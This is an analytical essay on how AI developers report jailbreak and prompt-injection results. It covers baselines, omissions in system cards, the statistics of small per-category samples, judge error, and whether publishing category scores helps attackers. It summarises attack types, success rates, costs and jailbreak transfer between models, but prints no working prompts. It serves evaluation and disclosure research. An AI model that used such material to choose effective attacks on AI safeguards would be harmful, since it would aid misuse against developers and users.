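A reported change is hard to use without the starting level. A drop of two percentage points in unsafe responses could be from 3% to 1%, which removes most of the problem, or from 42% to 40%, which hardly matters. Buyers also can't compare the result with one from Anthropic or OpenAI, because neither company uses Google's starting point.

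Publishing absolute rates gives strictly more information than Google's format of reporting changes, because a reader can calculate the change from two rates but can't calculate the rates from the change. Google's format still has some merit, since the change between two models on the same test is arguably the more meaningful result. OpenAI's experience shows that absolute rates on deliberately hard tests mean little on their own, and that readers may mistake them for everyday failure rates. For Google's newest generation, Gray Swan's tracker entry for Gemini 4 Neon provides absolute figures by category from outside Google.

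### What the cards leave out

Some omissions are deliberate. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 reports that testers found no jailbreak of critical severity and links to a partly redacted risk report. That finding sets an upper limit on the severity of the jailbreaks found but doesn't give a rate, since it would be equally true if testers had found no jailbreaks or dozens of less serious ones.

OpenAI mostly gives reasons other than secrecy for what it leaves out. It retired its tests for Connectors and for search and function-calling because recent models had "saturated" them, meaning scores were too close to perfect to distinguish one model from another. For privacy, its forecast of everyday violations covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecast also leaves out conversations with images or audio. OpenAI made the forecast for Sol but not for the two cheaper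 models, Terra and Luna, because it was still extending the method.

Developers sometimes leave a product out of a card or publish the card after releasing the model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 did not cover the more expensive Pro version. xAI launched Grok 4 without a card in July 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*), and its card is dated 20 August. A few months earlier, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro and promised that a card was "forthcoming", but it had still not appeared a week after that statement (Fortune, 2025). Even if the eventual card is detailed, customers can't examine the tests it describes when they first decide whether to use the model.

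Cards also change after publication. OpenAI lists its revisions to the GPT-6 Astra card in a change log, with entries dated 9, 22 and 29 September. One revision corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted, and another removed a chart comparing metrics because it could confuse readers. As a result, two people who cite the GPT-6 Astra card may be citing different numbers.

### Following a trend from one card to the next

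Section headings change less than tests do from one system card to the next. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for GPT-6.1 Terra, and its October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), both have sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection. But the October update lists only conversational jailbreak tests and omits the fixed set that OpenAI had introduced a month earlier. OpenAI reorganised the document for its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), moving jailbreak results from a chapter on robustness to one on preparedness for severe risks.

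The harm categories also change. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI merged "hate" and "harassment" because they overlapped, and renamed "violence" as "gore" to distinguish it from requests for help with violent crime. The renamed test stayed the same, so readers who see the note can still compare its scores with earlier ones. But nobody can reconstruct the merged category's score by averaging the two old scores without knowing which cases OpenAI removed as duplicates. Two months later, the main measure changed from "not unsafe", which checked the model's output, to "safe completion", which also covers its actions.

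OpenAI advises readers not to compare scores from different cards. Instead, it runs its older models on each new test and publishes the results side by side, which is how the injection table can cover GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6. This method works well for two or three generations, but badly when the new test consists of attacks made to beat the older models.

Anthropic has kept largely the same surfaces but changed the tests within them. It measured Sonnet 5's improvement in resisting injections partly on a new benchmark, and it introduced a new set of election-related conversations for Opus 5. Each change may have improved the tests, but such changes can also mislead readers. In the coding results, a reader who didn't know which model had answered the requests would have blamed Fable 5.1 for a result that was probably due to a stronger attacker.

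xAI's unchanging rows make a trend easy to follow, though three of the five are so close to zero that they have little left to reveal. Developers could get the benefits of both approaches by running the old test alongside the new one for at least one more generation. They have a reason to keep doing so even after the scores approach perfection, because models can get worse again, as GPT-6.2 Astra did. OpenAI already reruns old jailbreaks to check that they no longer work, and it would cost the company little to publish the result as a number.

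## Can a score for each category be measured reliably?

Splitting a test into categories leaves fewer cases in each, so chance affects each category's score more than it affects the aggregate score. Even if a developer reruns identical tests on every model, a change in one category's score may not reflect a change in the model. This is probably the best technical argument for publishing only an aggregate score.

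### No failures in 24

If a model refuses all 24 requests for one hazard in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, its measured attack success rate for that hazard is 0%. A model with a true rate of 10% would also refuse all 24 about 8% of the time (0.9^24 ≈ 0.08), so a measured rate of 0% doesn't rule out a true rate that high.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well. In the exact version, the upper end is the true rate at which a result this good would happen only 2.5% of the time. For a test of *n* cases with no failures:

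upper end = 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

| Cases, with no failures | Upper end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 24 | 14.2% |
| 129 | 2.8% |
| 264 | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. As the row for 129 cases shows, that result is compatible with attackers succeeding in one scenario out of 36.

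Most error bars on language model tests use an approximation designed for large samples, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ *n*). When the measured rate is zero, this formula gives an error of zero, even though 24 refusals in 24 cases don't prove that the model never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked the approximation on tens of thousands of simulated tests with known true rates. With 100 cases, its "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead, and both are easy to compute. For no failures in 24 cases, the upper ends of these intervals are 13.8% and 13.7%, so the choice between them hardly matters here.

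Bowyer and colleagues also argue that each sub-task in a benchmark needs its own error bars, based on its own cases rather than on the size of the whole benchmark.

Repeated attempts on the same cases don't solve the problem either. In February, Anthropic reported that no injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in its coding test, with 200 attempts at each goal. The other 200-attempt figures in Anthropic's table are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40 goals and 8,000 attempts in total. If the attempts were independent, the upper end of the confidence interval would be below 0.05%. But attempts at the same goal tend to succeed or fail together. If we count goals instead, the result is none in 40, and as many as 8.8% of similar goals could be breakable.

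The desktop test in the same card was smaller still. It almost certainly had 14 scenarios, because all its 200-attempt figures are multiples of one fourteenth. The interval runs from 49% to 95% for the 11 scenarios broken without extra safeguards, and from 29% to 82% for the eight broken with them. Those two figures alone aren't enough to show that the safeguards helped. But the card has results for three models, each in two reasoning modes, and the safeguards lowered the figure in all six comparisons.

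Anthropic marked the best score in each column of these tables and noted that this ignores the margin of error, but it didn't print the margins. It did print 95% Wilson intervals elsewhere in the card, for an analysis of how often the model misbehaved in real conversations.

### How many prompts a full table needs

Comparing two models takes more cases than measuring one, because both scores are uncertain. If one model fails none of 24 requests and another fails four (17%), the difference is not statistically significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts.

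Testers can calculate in advance how many prompts they need. They usually aim for 80% power, meaning that they would detect a real difference four times out of five. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, each model needs roughly this many prompts:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true rates. Telling 1% from 3% requires 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0004, or about 765, prompts for each rate. The MLCommons scheme of eleven hazards and eight attack methods has 88 cells, so detecting this difference in every cell would require about 67,000 prompts per model.

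| True rates to tell apart | Prompts per model, one cell | Prompts per model, 88 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 59 | 5,200 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 | 38,000 |
| 1% and 3% | 765 | 67,000 |
| 0.1% and 0.3% | 7,820 | 688,000 |

A small test can therefore reveal a large weakness. Saban's skill-file attack succeeded in 40 of 40 attempts and would have stood out in far fewer. Comparing two models that both do well takes a much larger test. Unfortunately, those are the comparisons that matter for the most dangerous hazards, where even a 1% failure rate may be too high.

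A published rate can be based on few responses. In the MLCommons benchmark, each hazard's baseline rate comes from only 192 responses to plain requests, pooled across all eight models, so a rate for a single model would come from 24. The two lowest rates Maple and colleagues report are 1.56% for violent crimes and 3.65% for indiscriminate weapons. These correspond to three and seven unsafe responses, a difference too small to support a ranking.

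### The worst cell looks worse than it is

Noise also makes a model look weaker in some categories than in others when it isn't. If a model's true failure rate is 10% in every one of the 88 cells, with 24 prompts in each, about seven cells will show no failures by chance. The worst cell will show between six and seven failures on average, a rate of about 27%. The model would appear perfect in some categories and alarmingly weak in one, although it is equally weak in all of them.

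This is a problem for anyone who publishes a worst-category score, because the highest of many noisy scores is nearly always too high. The error grows with the number of categories. With 240 prompts per cell instead of 24, the worst cell would average about 15%, much closer to the true value.

The error can also make a failed fix look successful. If the company spent a month on the 27% category, achieved nothing and tested it again with new prompts, the score would probably drop to around 10%. The company could believe in good faith that it had fixed the problem. Testers can guard against this by retesting the worst cells with new prompts before they publish.

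Chance can't explain every high category score. For example, Franco's figure for psychological manipulation is 45.6%, compared with an overall rate of about 8%. The study averaged about 142 requests per subcategory, so chance couldn't plausibly produce a gap that large.

### What repeated attempts reveal

Category scores change with the number of attempts, and the change is hard to predict from the single-attempt success rate. In the desktop test of Opus 4.6, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. At that rate, the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, gives 86% after ten attempts. The reported figure after 200 attempts was only 78.6%, even though the attacker could refine its attacks along the way, because the risk differed so much between scenarios.

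Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this observation into a method of prediction. They assume that each harmful request has its own chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts *N*, the share of requests that an attacker breaks at least once is approximately:

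1 − [Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β)] × *N*^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The parameter α depends mainly on how many requests have almost no chance of success. When there are many such requests, α is small and the curve flattens early.

A beta distribution with α of about 0.29 and β of about 1.35 matches both Opus 4.6 figures. Under this distribution, at least one of ten attempts would succeed in about half the scenarios, and reaching 86% of scenarios would take more than 800 attempts. This is a rough illustration because there are only 14 scenarios, but it shows that assuming equal risk across scenarios can be badly misleading.

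Feng's team tested the beta method on 159 harmful requests, using three automated attackers, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The simpler approach, which applies the independent-attempts formula to each request's observed rate, was off by 12.04 points. It assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, but many of these requests would have succeeded with more attempts. When the beta method used only 40 of the 159 requests, its average error rose to 2.9 points, which is encouraging for small categories.

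Their results also show that changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that made random changes to the text did worse on the first attempt than one that added machine-generated suffixes. By the fifteenth attempt, the random-change attack was ahead, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 92.62% of requests, compared with 75.16% for the suffix attack.

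Which of two categories looks weaker can also depend on the number of attempts. Suppose every fraud request succeeds 5% of the time, while one in five privacy requests succeeds half the time and the rest never succeed. On a single attempt, privacy requests succeed twice as often as fraud requests (10% against 5%). After 50 attempts at each request, the attacker has succeeded with 92% of the fraud requests but only 20% of the privacy ones. A developer who sees the results for both one attempt and 50 will know that fraud defenses need general improvement, while privacy defenses need fixes for a few specific cases.

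### When two rates can be compared

Confidence intervals account only for chance. Chouldechova and colleagues are more concerned with comparisons that would be wrong even with unlimited data. They argue that an attack success rate is an estimate of an underlying quantity, and that comparing two such rates is sound if the comparison meets two conditions.

The first is conceptual coherence, which means the underlying quantities must be worth comparing. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. No sample size could make that comparison valid. Comparing one attack's best result in 392 tries with another's result from a single try is the same kind of mistake.

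Chouldechova's team tested how much repetition alone can achieve by sending 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, an older model, 50 times each with the randomness setting turned up. At least one response was judged a success for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% for the best jailbreak they tried on that model, also with about 50 attempts. The judges weren't identical, so the five-point gap isn't exact, but most of the jailbreak's apparent effectiveness may have come from repeated attempts.

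The second condition is measurement validity, meaning that a test must measure what it is labeled as measuring. Category scores can fail this condition. Chu and colleagues found that "political activities" had the highest attack success rate of any category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 80%. Chouldechova's team read the ten requests in that category and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven, and clearly wouldn't in two. The models had mostly answered questions they were arguably allowed to answer. In the adult content category, one request classed as harmful asked for tips on using dating apps.

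Although the category score was wrong, reviewers could see from it where to look for the bad requests. An aggregate score would have included the same requests, but nobody would have noticed them.

### How the judge changes the ranking

Validity also depends on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* applied three judging procedures to eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests per model. The first procedure counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second used a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third asked a language model, Qwen3, to check whether the response was specific and convincing.

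| Attack type | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two procedures and last under the third. The researchers found the reason when they read the 50 final responses from one model. Of these, 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing it nor helping with it.

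The classifier was far more generous than Qwen3 in scoring translation and far harsher in scoring fictional scenarios, so readers can't adjust the scores by assuming that one judge is always stricter. The researchers ran the experiment only once, used old or small models, and had no independent set of correct labels for the responses. But a difference of 93 percentage points on the same attack is much too large to be due to chance.

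Changing the number of responses allowed per request also reversed the ranking of two attacks. Against one of the models, an attack that repeatedly rewrote the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 responses, and a fictional-scenario attack succeeded 32% of the time with one. When the researchers allowed each attack up to five responses, rewriting fell to 16% and the fictional scenario rose to 66%. The change also removed most of the rewriting attack's separate starting points, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

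Judge errors do the most damage in categories where the model is nearly safe. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula:

expected score = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of safe responses wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose a judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 2% of safe responses. In a category with a true success rate of 5%, the expected score is 6.4%, which is tolerable. In a category with a true rate of 0.5%, the expected score is 2.4%, nearly five times the true rate, and most of the recorded successes are false alarms. Testing more prompts would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct this error.

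### Remedies

The easiest improvement is to print the counts, because readers can compute a confidence interval from "0 of 24" but not from "0%". Developers should also state the attempt budget and give every model the same one, preferably reporting results at several budgets so that readers can see where rankings change. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from FAR.AI, treats the budget as the result and ranks models by attack cost.

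Evaluators can merge cells that have too few responses. With 24 responses in each of the 88 cells, each hazard has 192 responses and each method has 264. The 19 rates for whole hazards and methods are much steadier than the 88 separate rates, although they can hide a model's weakness to a particular combination of hazard and method. Evaluators should choose the groups before they see the results, because otherwise a developer could hide a bad result by merging its cell into a large, safe one.

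Statistical shrinkage is a gentler alternative, which moves each small category's rate towards the overall average. The more cases a category has, the less its rate moves. Feng and colleagues use the beta distribution for individual requests, and the same arithmetic works for categories:

adjusted rate = (failures + α) ÷ (cases + α + β)

With α = 4 and β = 36, the starting assumption is a 10% failure rate, with as much weight as 40 cases. The estimate for a category with 6 failures in 24 cases then falls from 25% to 15.6%, while the estimate for one with 60 failures in 240 falls only to 22.9%. This corrects much of the exaggeration in the worst-scoring category. But if the true rate is 25%, shrinkage understates the vulnerability, which may be a more serious safety mistake than overstating it. Evaluators who shrink their rates should publish the raw counts beside them.

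The judge needs its own error rates, ideally for each category and each type of attack. Evaluators can then reverse the formula for the expected score and estimate the true rate:

true rate = (score − share wrongly flagged) ÷ (share caught − share wrongly flagged)

To establish that a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, give or take one percentage point, people would have to check about 750 safe responses that resemble those in the real test. The MLCommons judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses in its calibration set but flagged only 18.65% of all responses to attacks in the benchmark, so the calibration rate can't apply to the benchmark.

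### Larger tests or fewer categories?

Combining the categories does give a more precise score. If a model failed 10% of 2,112 prompts spread evenly over the 88 cells, the margin of error on its overall score would be about 1.3 percentage points. But many readers are concerned with a particular hazard, and a hospital worried about privacy learns little from a precise average over eleven of them. Averaging also doesn't correct for a biased judge, an unequal attempt budget or a badly chosen set of requests.

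A test of 67,000 prompts is also more practical than it sounds, because testers can reuse each request with all eight attack methods. They would need about 765 different requests per hazard, or roughly 8,400 in all. The public MLCommons set has about 12,000, although many would fail the benchmark's screening. Running 67,000 prompts is feasible too, since participants in Gray Swan's competition made about 272,000 attempts. Human labels for checking the judge are harder to get, as are good requests in fields where only specialists can write them or recognise a dangerous answer.

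So imprecision is mainly a reason to run larger tests and to test some cells more than others. An evaluator could begin with about 60 prompts in each cell, or 5,200 in total, which is enough to tell a 10% failure rate from a 30% one. It could then run several hundred fresh prompts in the cells that look weak and in those where even rare failures would be serious. For the rest, it could publish the merged totals and the raw counts. A buyer learns more from "no failures in 60, so the true rate is probably below 6%" than from "0%" or no figure at all.

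## Do category scores help attackers?

With a larger test, a hospital could see more precisely where a model is weak, but attackers could read the same table. The case for keeping the table private depends on how much it adds to what attackers already know and on who else could use it.

### The case for secrecy

Attackers who know nothing about a model have to find out which methods work on it. Suppose a model resists every attack in seven categories but fails against 20% of attacks in an eighth category. An attacker who picks categories at random will need 40 attempts on average to succeed once, while one who has seen the category scores will need five.

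Maple and colleagues add that an evaluator can release a withheld table later but can't take back a published one. They therefore judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause, not by the typical harm. They worry most about weaknesses that carry over from one model to another, and about open-weight models, whose developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

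Some weaknesses carry over from one model to another. The CyberScoop podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) covers jailbreaks that worked first on small open-weight models and then on leading ones. Pelrine reports in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak for one DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A table of one model's weak categories might therefore guide attacks on several others.

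A table that compares models also shows an attacker which one to use. Someone who wants help with a crime can pick any model on the market, so protecting one model well does little good if a published ranking points to a less protected one of similar ability.

### What attackers can find out for themselves

The main reply is that attackers can run their own tests. In the example, the table saved the attacker 35 attempts, which an automated attacker could run for very little money. Even FAR.AI's reliable jailbreaks of two leading models cost under $300 each, and finding a weak category takes much less work.

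Knowing the category also doesn't give an attacker a working attack. A score of 20% for role-play is an average over the testers' own prompts, which the attacker hasn't seen, so the attacker's role-play prompts might all fail.

Keeping category scores secret may hurt buyers more than attackers. An attacker can stop at the first success, but a buyer needs a success rate for each category, and measuring those rates can take hundreds of prompts and a reliable judge. Artificial Analysis built its index partly to help users and decision-makers choose a model, and few of them could run such tests themselves.

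This reply assumes that probing has no consequences. If a developer closes an account after ten suspicious requests, the uninformed attacker in the example needs about four accounts, while the informed one usually needs only one. With an open-weight model, the attacker can probe on a private computer, where the developer can't monitor the requests. So the table saves attackers the least effort on the models that are hardest to repair, which weakens one of the main arguments for secrecy.

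### Theories of disclosure

Computer security experts have long distrusted secrecy. In the 19th century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The equivalent for AI is to assume that attackers will find the weak categories and to build safeguards that work anyway.

Kerckhoffs's principle is about design, though, and doesn't imply that someone who knows of an unrepaired weakness should announce it. AI models also lack anything like a key. Users of a cipher can each choose their own key and replace it if somebody steals it, whereas a jailbreak that works for one customer of a model will often work for all of them.

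The legal scholar Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to explain why cryptographers favour openness while armies favour secrecy. He sorted disclosures by how much they help each side:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

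Whether category scores help attackers depends largely on whether attackers can try again. A hidden defence works best against a first attack and becomes less useful if attackers can probe it repeatedly and learn from each attempt. Swire gives firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms as examples of systems that can be attacked repeatedly with little effort. A public chatbot is in the same position. A closely monitored model that only vetted customers can use is closer to the military case.

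The security specialist Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, objected that defenders can't easily estimate how much attackers learn from each attack, and that underestimating it leads to bad decisions. Swire agreed that it was often hard to estimate. Nobody has measured how much attackers learn from category scores, so the claim that they would learn little is a judgement.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, applied similar reasoning to AI research after OpenAI delayed the release of its larger GPT-2 language models. They ask first whether attackers would get the information anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other, and then whether they could use it. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone," skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. For a category table, that probably means someone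 who can write a decent attack prompt but wouldn't think to test eight methods systematically. An expert would find the weak category without help, and a complete novice might not be able to exploit it.

They also reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. A researcher should ask what decision would be best if the whole field adopted it.

### Comparing harm and benefit

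These ideas fit into a simple model:

harm = (attackers who lack the information and could use it) × (increase in each one's chance of success) × (damage per success)

benefit = (successful attacks expected anyway) × (share that a repair or a change of product prevents) × (damage per success)

Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model. Of these, 900 would find the weak category by themselves and have a 20% chance of success, and the other 100 would have a 5% chance, which makes 185 successful attacks. If a published table of category scores raised the chance to 20% for ten of those 100, it would add 1.5 successful attacks. Publishing the table would be worthwhile if it prevented even 1% of the original 185.

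The result is very different if few attackers already know about the weakness. If ten attackers would find it on their own and 500 others could use the table, publication would add 75 successes to the roughly 50 expected anyway. Only a fast and nearly complete repair could justify that increase. If nobody can repair or avoid the weakness, publication has no benefit to offset any harm it causes.

Damage per success appears in both formulas, so severity alone doesn't decide the matter. Shevlane and Dafoe note that greater potential harm amplifies the effects of disclosure in both directions. But the other terms may also differ for severe hazards. Maple and colleagues point out that knowledge is a major obstacle for people who want weapons of mass destruction, which suggests that there are many would-be attackers but few who already know what they need. An average over many decisions is also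 a poor guide if one mistake could be catastrophic.

The benefit of publishing scores also differs between prompt injections and jailbreaks. Customers are the victims of prompt injections, so they can use the scores to avoid weak products. A company that sees a 9% attack success rate for coding tasks and a rate near zero for desktop tasks can keep the coding tool away from untrusted files. Jailbreaks, however, are attacks by customers themselves. An honest company that switches models may protect its own reputation, but criminals can keep using the vulnerable model. Publishing jailbreak scores therefore prevents harm mainly if it gets the developer to improve the model.

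Developers already know the results they publish in their own system cards, so publication can help only through pressure from customers, journalists and regulators, or through outside researchers who study the problem.

### What happened with software flaws

Software companies have faced this kind of pressure for decades, and it seems to work. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. An earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), estimated that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

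Attackers responded to disclosure as well. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. After full disclosure, attacks began sooner and reached more of the possible targets, but their total volume was no higher. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, which used security alerts from 960 organisations, also found faster attacks, with a slightly lower total volume. Disclosure apparently affects the timing and reach of attacks more than their volume, which is bad for defenders unless they can act quickly.

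Flaws drew far more attacks when more detail about them was public. *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, by the Cyentia Institute and the firm Kenna Security, found that flaws with public exploit code (a ready-made program that takes advantage of a flaw) saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity as flaws without it. When the code came out before a patch, attacks started 98 days earlier on average, and organisations fixed the flaw no sooner.

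The 15-fold difference probably overstates the effect of the code, since people are more likely to write it for flaws that are worth attacking. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, on an earlier study by the same two organisations, notes that public code also helps security companies recognise attacks, so part of the apparent increase could be better detection.

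The notices in these studies identified a specific defect in a specific product. A category score is much vaguer, so it should help attackers less. But it may also put less pressure on developers, because an engineer can't work out what to repair from "weak against role-play".

### How far developers can patch a model

Shevlane and Dafoe thought disclosure often suits software because a vendor can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw entirely, and automatic updates deliver it. They expected AI to be different. In one of their examples, criminals committed fraud by imitating a chief executive's voice over the telephone. This exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

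Their conclusion doesn't directly apply to category scores. They were discussing research that gives attackers a new tool, while a category score describes a weakness that the product's developer can work on. In that respect it is closer to a software flaw.

Repairs to a model are less complete than repairs to software, however. A programmer can remove a defect by changing a few lines of code, but no particular lines make a model weak against role-play. More training might reduce the failure rate from 20% to 5%, and a later version might lose some of the improvement, as GPT-6.2 Astra did. Saban quotes OpenAI's admission that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved".

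A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once by retraining it or adding a filter. With software that users must update, attackers can study a patch and target users who haven't installed it. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that patching a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks. Organisations take about 22 days to fix half of the flaws in their Google and Microsoft products, but more than 900 days for SAP and Linux, according to the Cyentia Institute. Customers of a hosted model don't face this delay, so after a fix the developer can publish the old score with much less risk.

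The developer of an open-weight model can release a better version, but attackers can keep using the old one indefinitely. Waiting three months before publishing category scores would give customers time to add their own filters. Those filters help against prompt injections, but they don't stop a criminal who runs the model without them.

### Ranking what evaluators could publish

The software studies suggest that the risk depends less on whether evaluators publish than on how much an attacker could do with what they publish. The following order, from least to most useful, is a judgement based on how much work the attacker would still have to do:

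| Published detail | What the attacker learns | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Which model is weakest on average | A method and a prompt that suit the crime |
| Hazard category | Which model is weakest for the intended crime | A method and a prompt |
| Method category | Which kind of attack to try first | A prompt, and luck, since the method may fail for that crime |
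| Cell combining hazard and method | Which kind of attack to try for that crime | A prompt |
| Description of the technique | How the attack works | Wording that this model accepts |
| Working prompt | The attack itself | Nothing, until the developer blocks it |

Hazard scores rank low in usefulness because attackers already know what harm they want to do. A method score is more useful, but learning the best of eight categories gives an attacker only as much information as three yes-or-no answers, and makes them at most eight times as efficient as choosing at random. A working fifty-word prompt, by contrast, is one of more possible texts than anyone could ever try. By this measure, publishing a table instead of an overall score reveals little compared with publishing the exact wording of a prompt.

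Category scores help attackers most when a model is much more vulnerable in some categories than in others. Pelrine reports that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested, including cyberattacks and terrorism. Splitting that result by domain gives attackers little help, because the success rates are nearly the same.

Single scores could also help attackers more than category scores when several models are involved. An attacker who hasn't chosen a model might get more from an overall ranking of ten models than from a detailed table about one.

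### Attacks rebuilt from descriptions

Saban's browser test is the best available evidence on the gap between a description of an attack and a working prompt. None of its 140 runs produced a successful attack, but only the 40 that used attacks rebuilt from other papers' descriptions bear directly on this gap. The true success rate of these rebuilt attacks could be as high as 8.8%, but the original papers reported rates of up to 98%.

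Saban also checked whether outsiders could reproduce the results of six such papers. In four cases, the model was no longer publicly available and the researchers had never released the exact wording, so nobody can fully repeat the experiment. Saban recommends that researchers publish the wording or the program that generates it. That would make the results easier to check but also give everyone the most dangerous item in the ranking. Maple and colleagues would instead let approved reviewers see such material in private.

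The failures suggest that descriptions help attackers much less than working prompts do. However, newer models may simply be more robust, and a real attacker would keep revising after a few failed runs.

A more serious problem is that these models were strongest on the browser surface. The coding attack that worked every time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also ordinary prose, written by hand without automated search. A category score reveals which surfaces are that weak, and a competent writer who knows this may not need anyone else's wording. The 40 failures are good evidence that descriptions give attackers little help against a well-protected category, but they don't show whether a label is harmless when the category is badly protected.

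AI may also be making descriptions more useful to attackers. In *NICE* (2026), an agent using a cheap model received only the reference number of a known software flaw. It looked up public information, including any existing exploit code, and tried to build a working demonstration of the attack. An independent evaluator accepted 60 of its 110 attempts, at an average cost of $0.73 per flaw. *FORGE* (2026) cites an earlier system that reproduced 51% of 841 flaws for $2.77 each. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) reports average costs of $4 to $5, including failed attempts, for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

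These agents had plenty of information to start from, because a public flaw comes with version numbers and often the patch. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested older agents on 80 web flaws and found that they did poorly when the information was incomplete. A description of a jailbreak technique might give a similar agent enough to start trying different wordings. If so, technique descriptions will become steadily more dangerous to publish. A label such as "encoding" or "role-play" gives an agent no comparable detail to work from.

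### Have attackers used these scores?

There seems to be no documented case of an attacker who chose a model or a method from a published category score.

The closest cases involve working prompts. Check Point's *CPR Finds Threat Actors Already Leveraging DeepSeek and Qwen* describes criminals who used Qwen to write software that steals personal information, and others who shared jailbreak prompts for DeepSeek. The security firm ReliaQuest found that jailbreaks for Claude, Grok and ChatGPT also continue to circulate, and that criminals usually choose among types of model by capability, reliability, cost and control. A published refusal rate is some evidence of reliability, so it could in principle influence that choice.

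Attackers could easily find the scores. FAR.AI published its ranking of models by attack cost on 29 July 2026, and the Russian site SecurityLab covered it three days later. Antipov's (2026) headline, *Инструкция по созданию ядерной бомбы за 58 долларов*, translates as "Instructions for building a nuclear bomb for 58 dollars". This is evidence that news of such rankings spreads quickly, but not that anyone has used one in an attack.

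The lack of a known case is weak evidence of safety, because attackers rarely explain how they picked a target and detailed tables haven't existed for long. Still, people who can copy a working jailbreak from a forum have little reason to study a table of percentages. The attackers most likely to benefit are those with no ready-made prompt to copy, and they would also be the hardest to observe.

### Training to the published categories

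Publishing category scores may also change what developers work on. If customers compare models on eight categories, developers have a reason to improve those eight and neglect the rest. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time in each of ten categories, and an evaluator publishes scores for eight. The developer could cut the average failure rate in those eight to 2% and leave the other two at 10%. Customers would see a fivefold improvement, but attacks in the two unpublished categories would still succeed as often as before.

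Saban blames similar neglect for the gap between browser and coding results. But if that is right, public testing also made browser agents much safer. Incomplete coverage leads to neglect of the other categories, so adding coding to the public tests would be better than removing browsers.

Separately, Maple and colleagues warn that developers can train against public test prompts and optimise against a public judge. Scores then improve without the model becoming more robust. A model might learn to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests in the same style. This could explain why three of the eight models in their benchmark gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests, but so could judge errors or real robustness.

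Neither problem is a reason to prefer an aggregate score. A developer can train a model to improve its average just as easily, and will tend to start with the categories that are easiest to fix. If a model fails 10% of the time in each of eight categories, eliminating failures in the two easiest lowers the average to 7.5%. With a table, readers would at least see that the other six categories hadn't changed.

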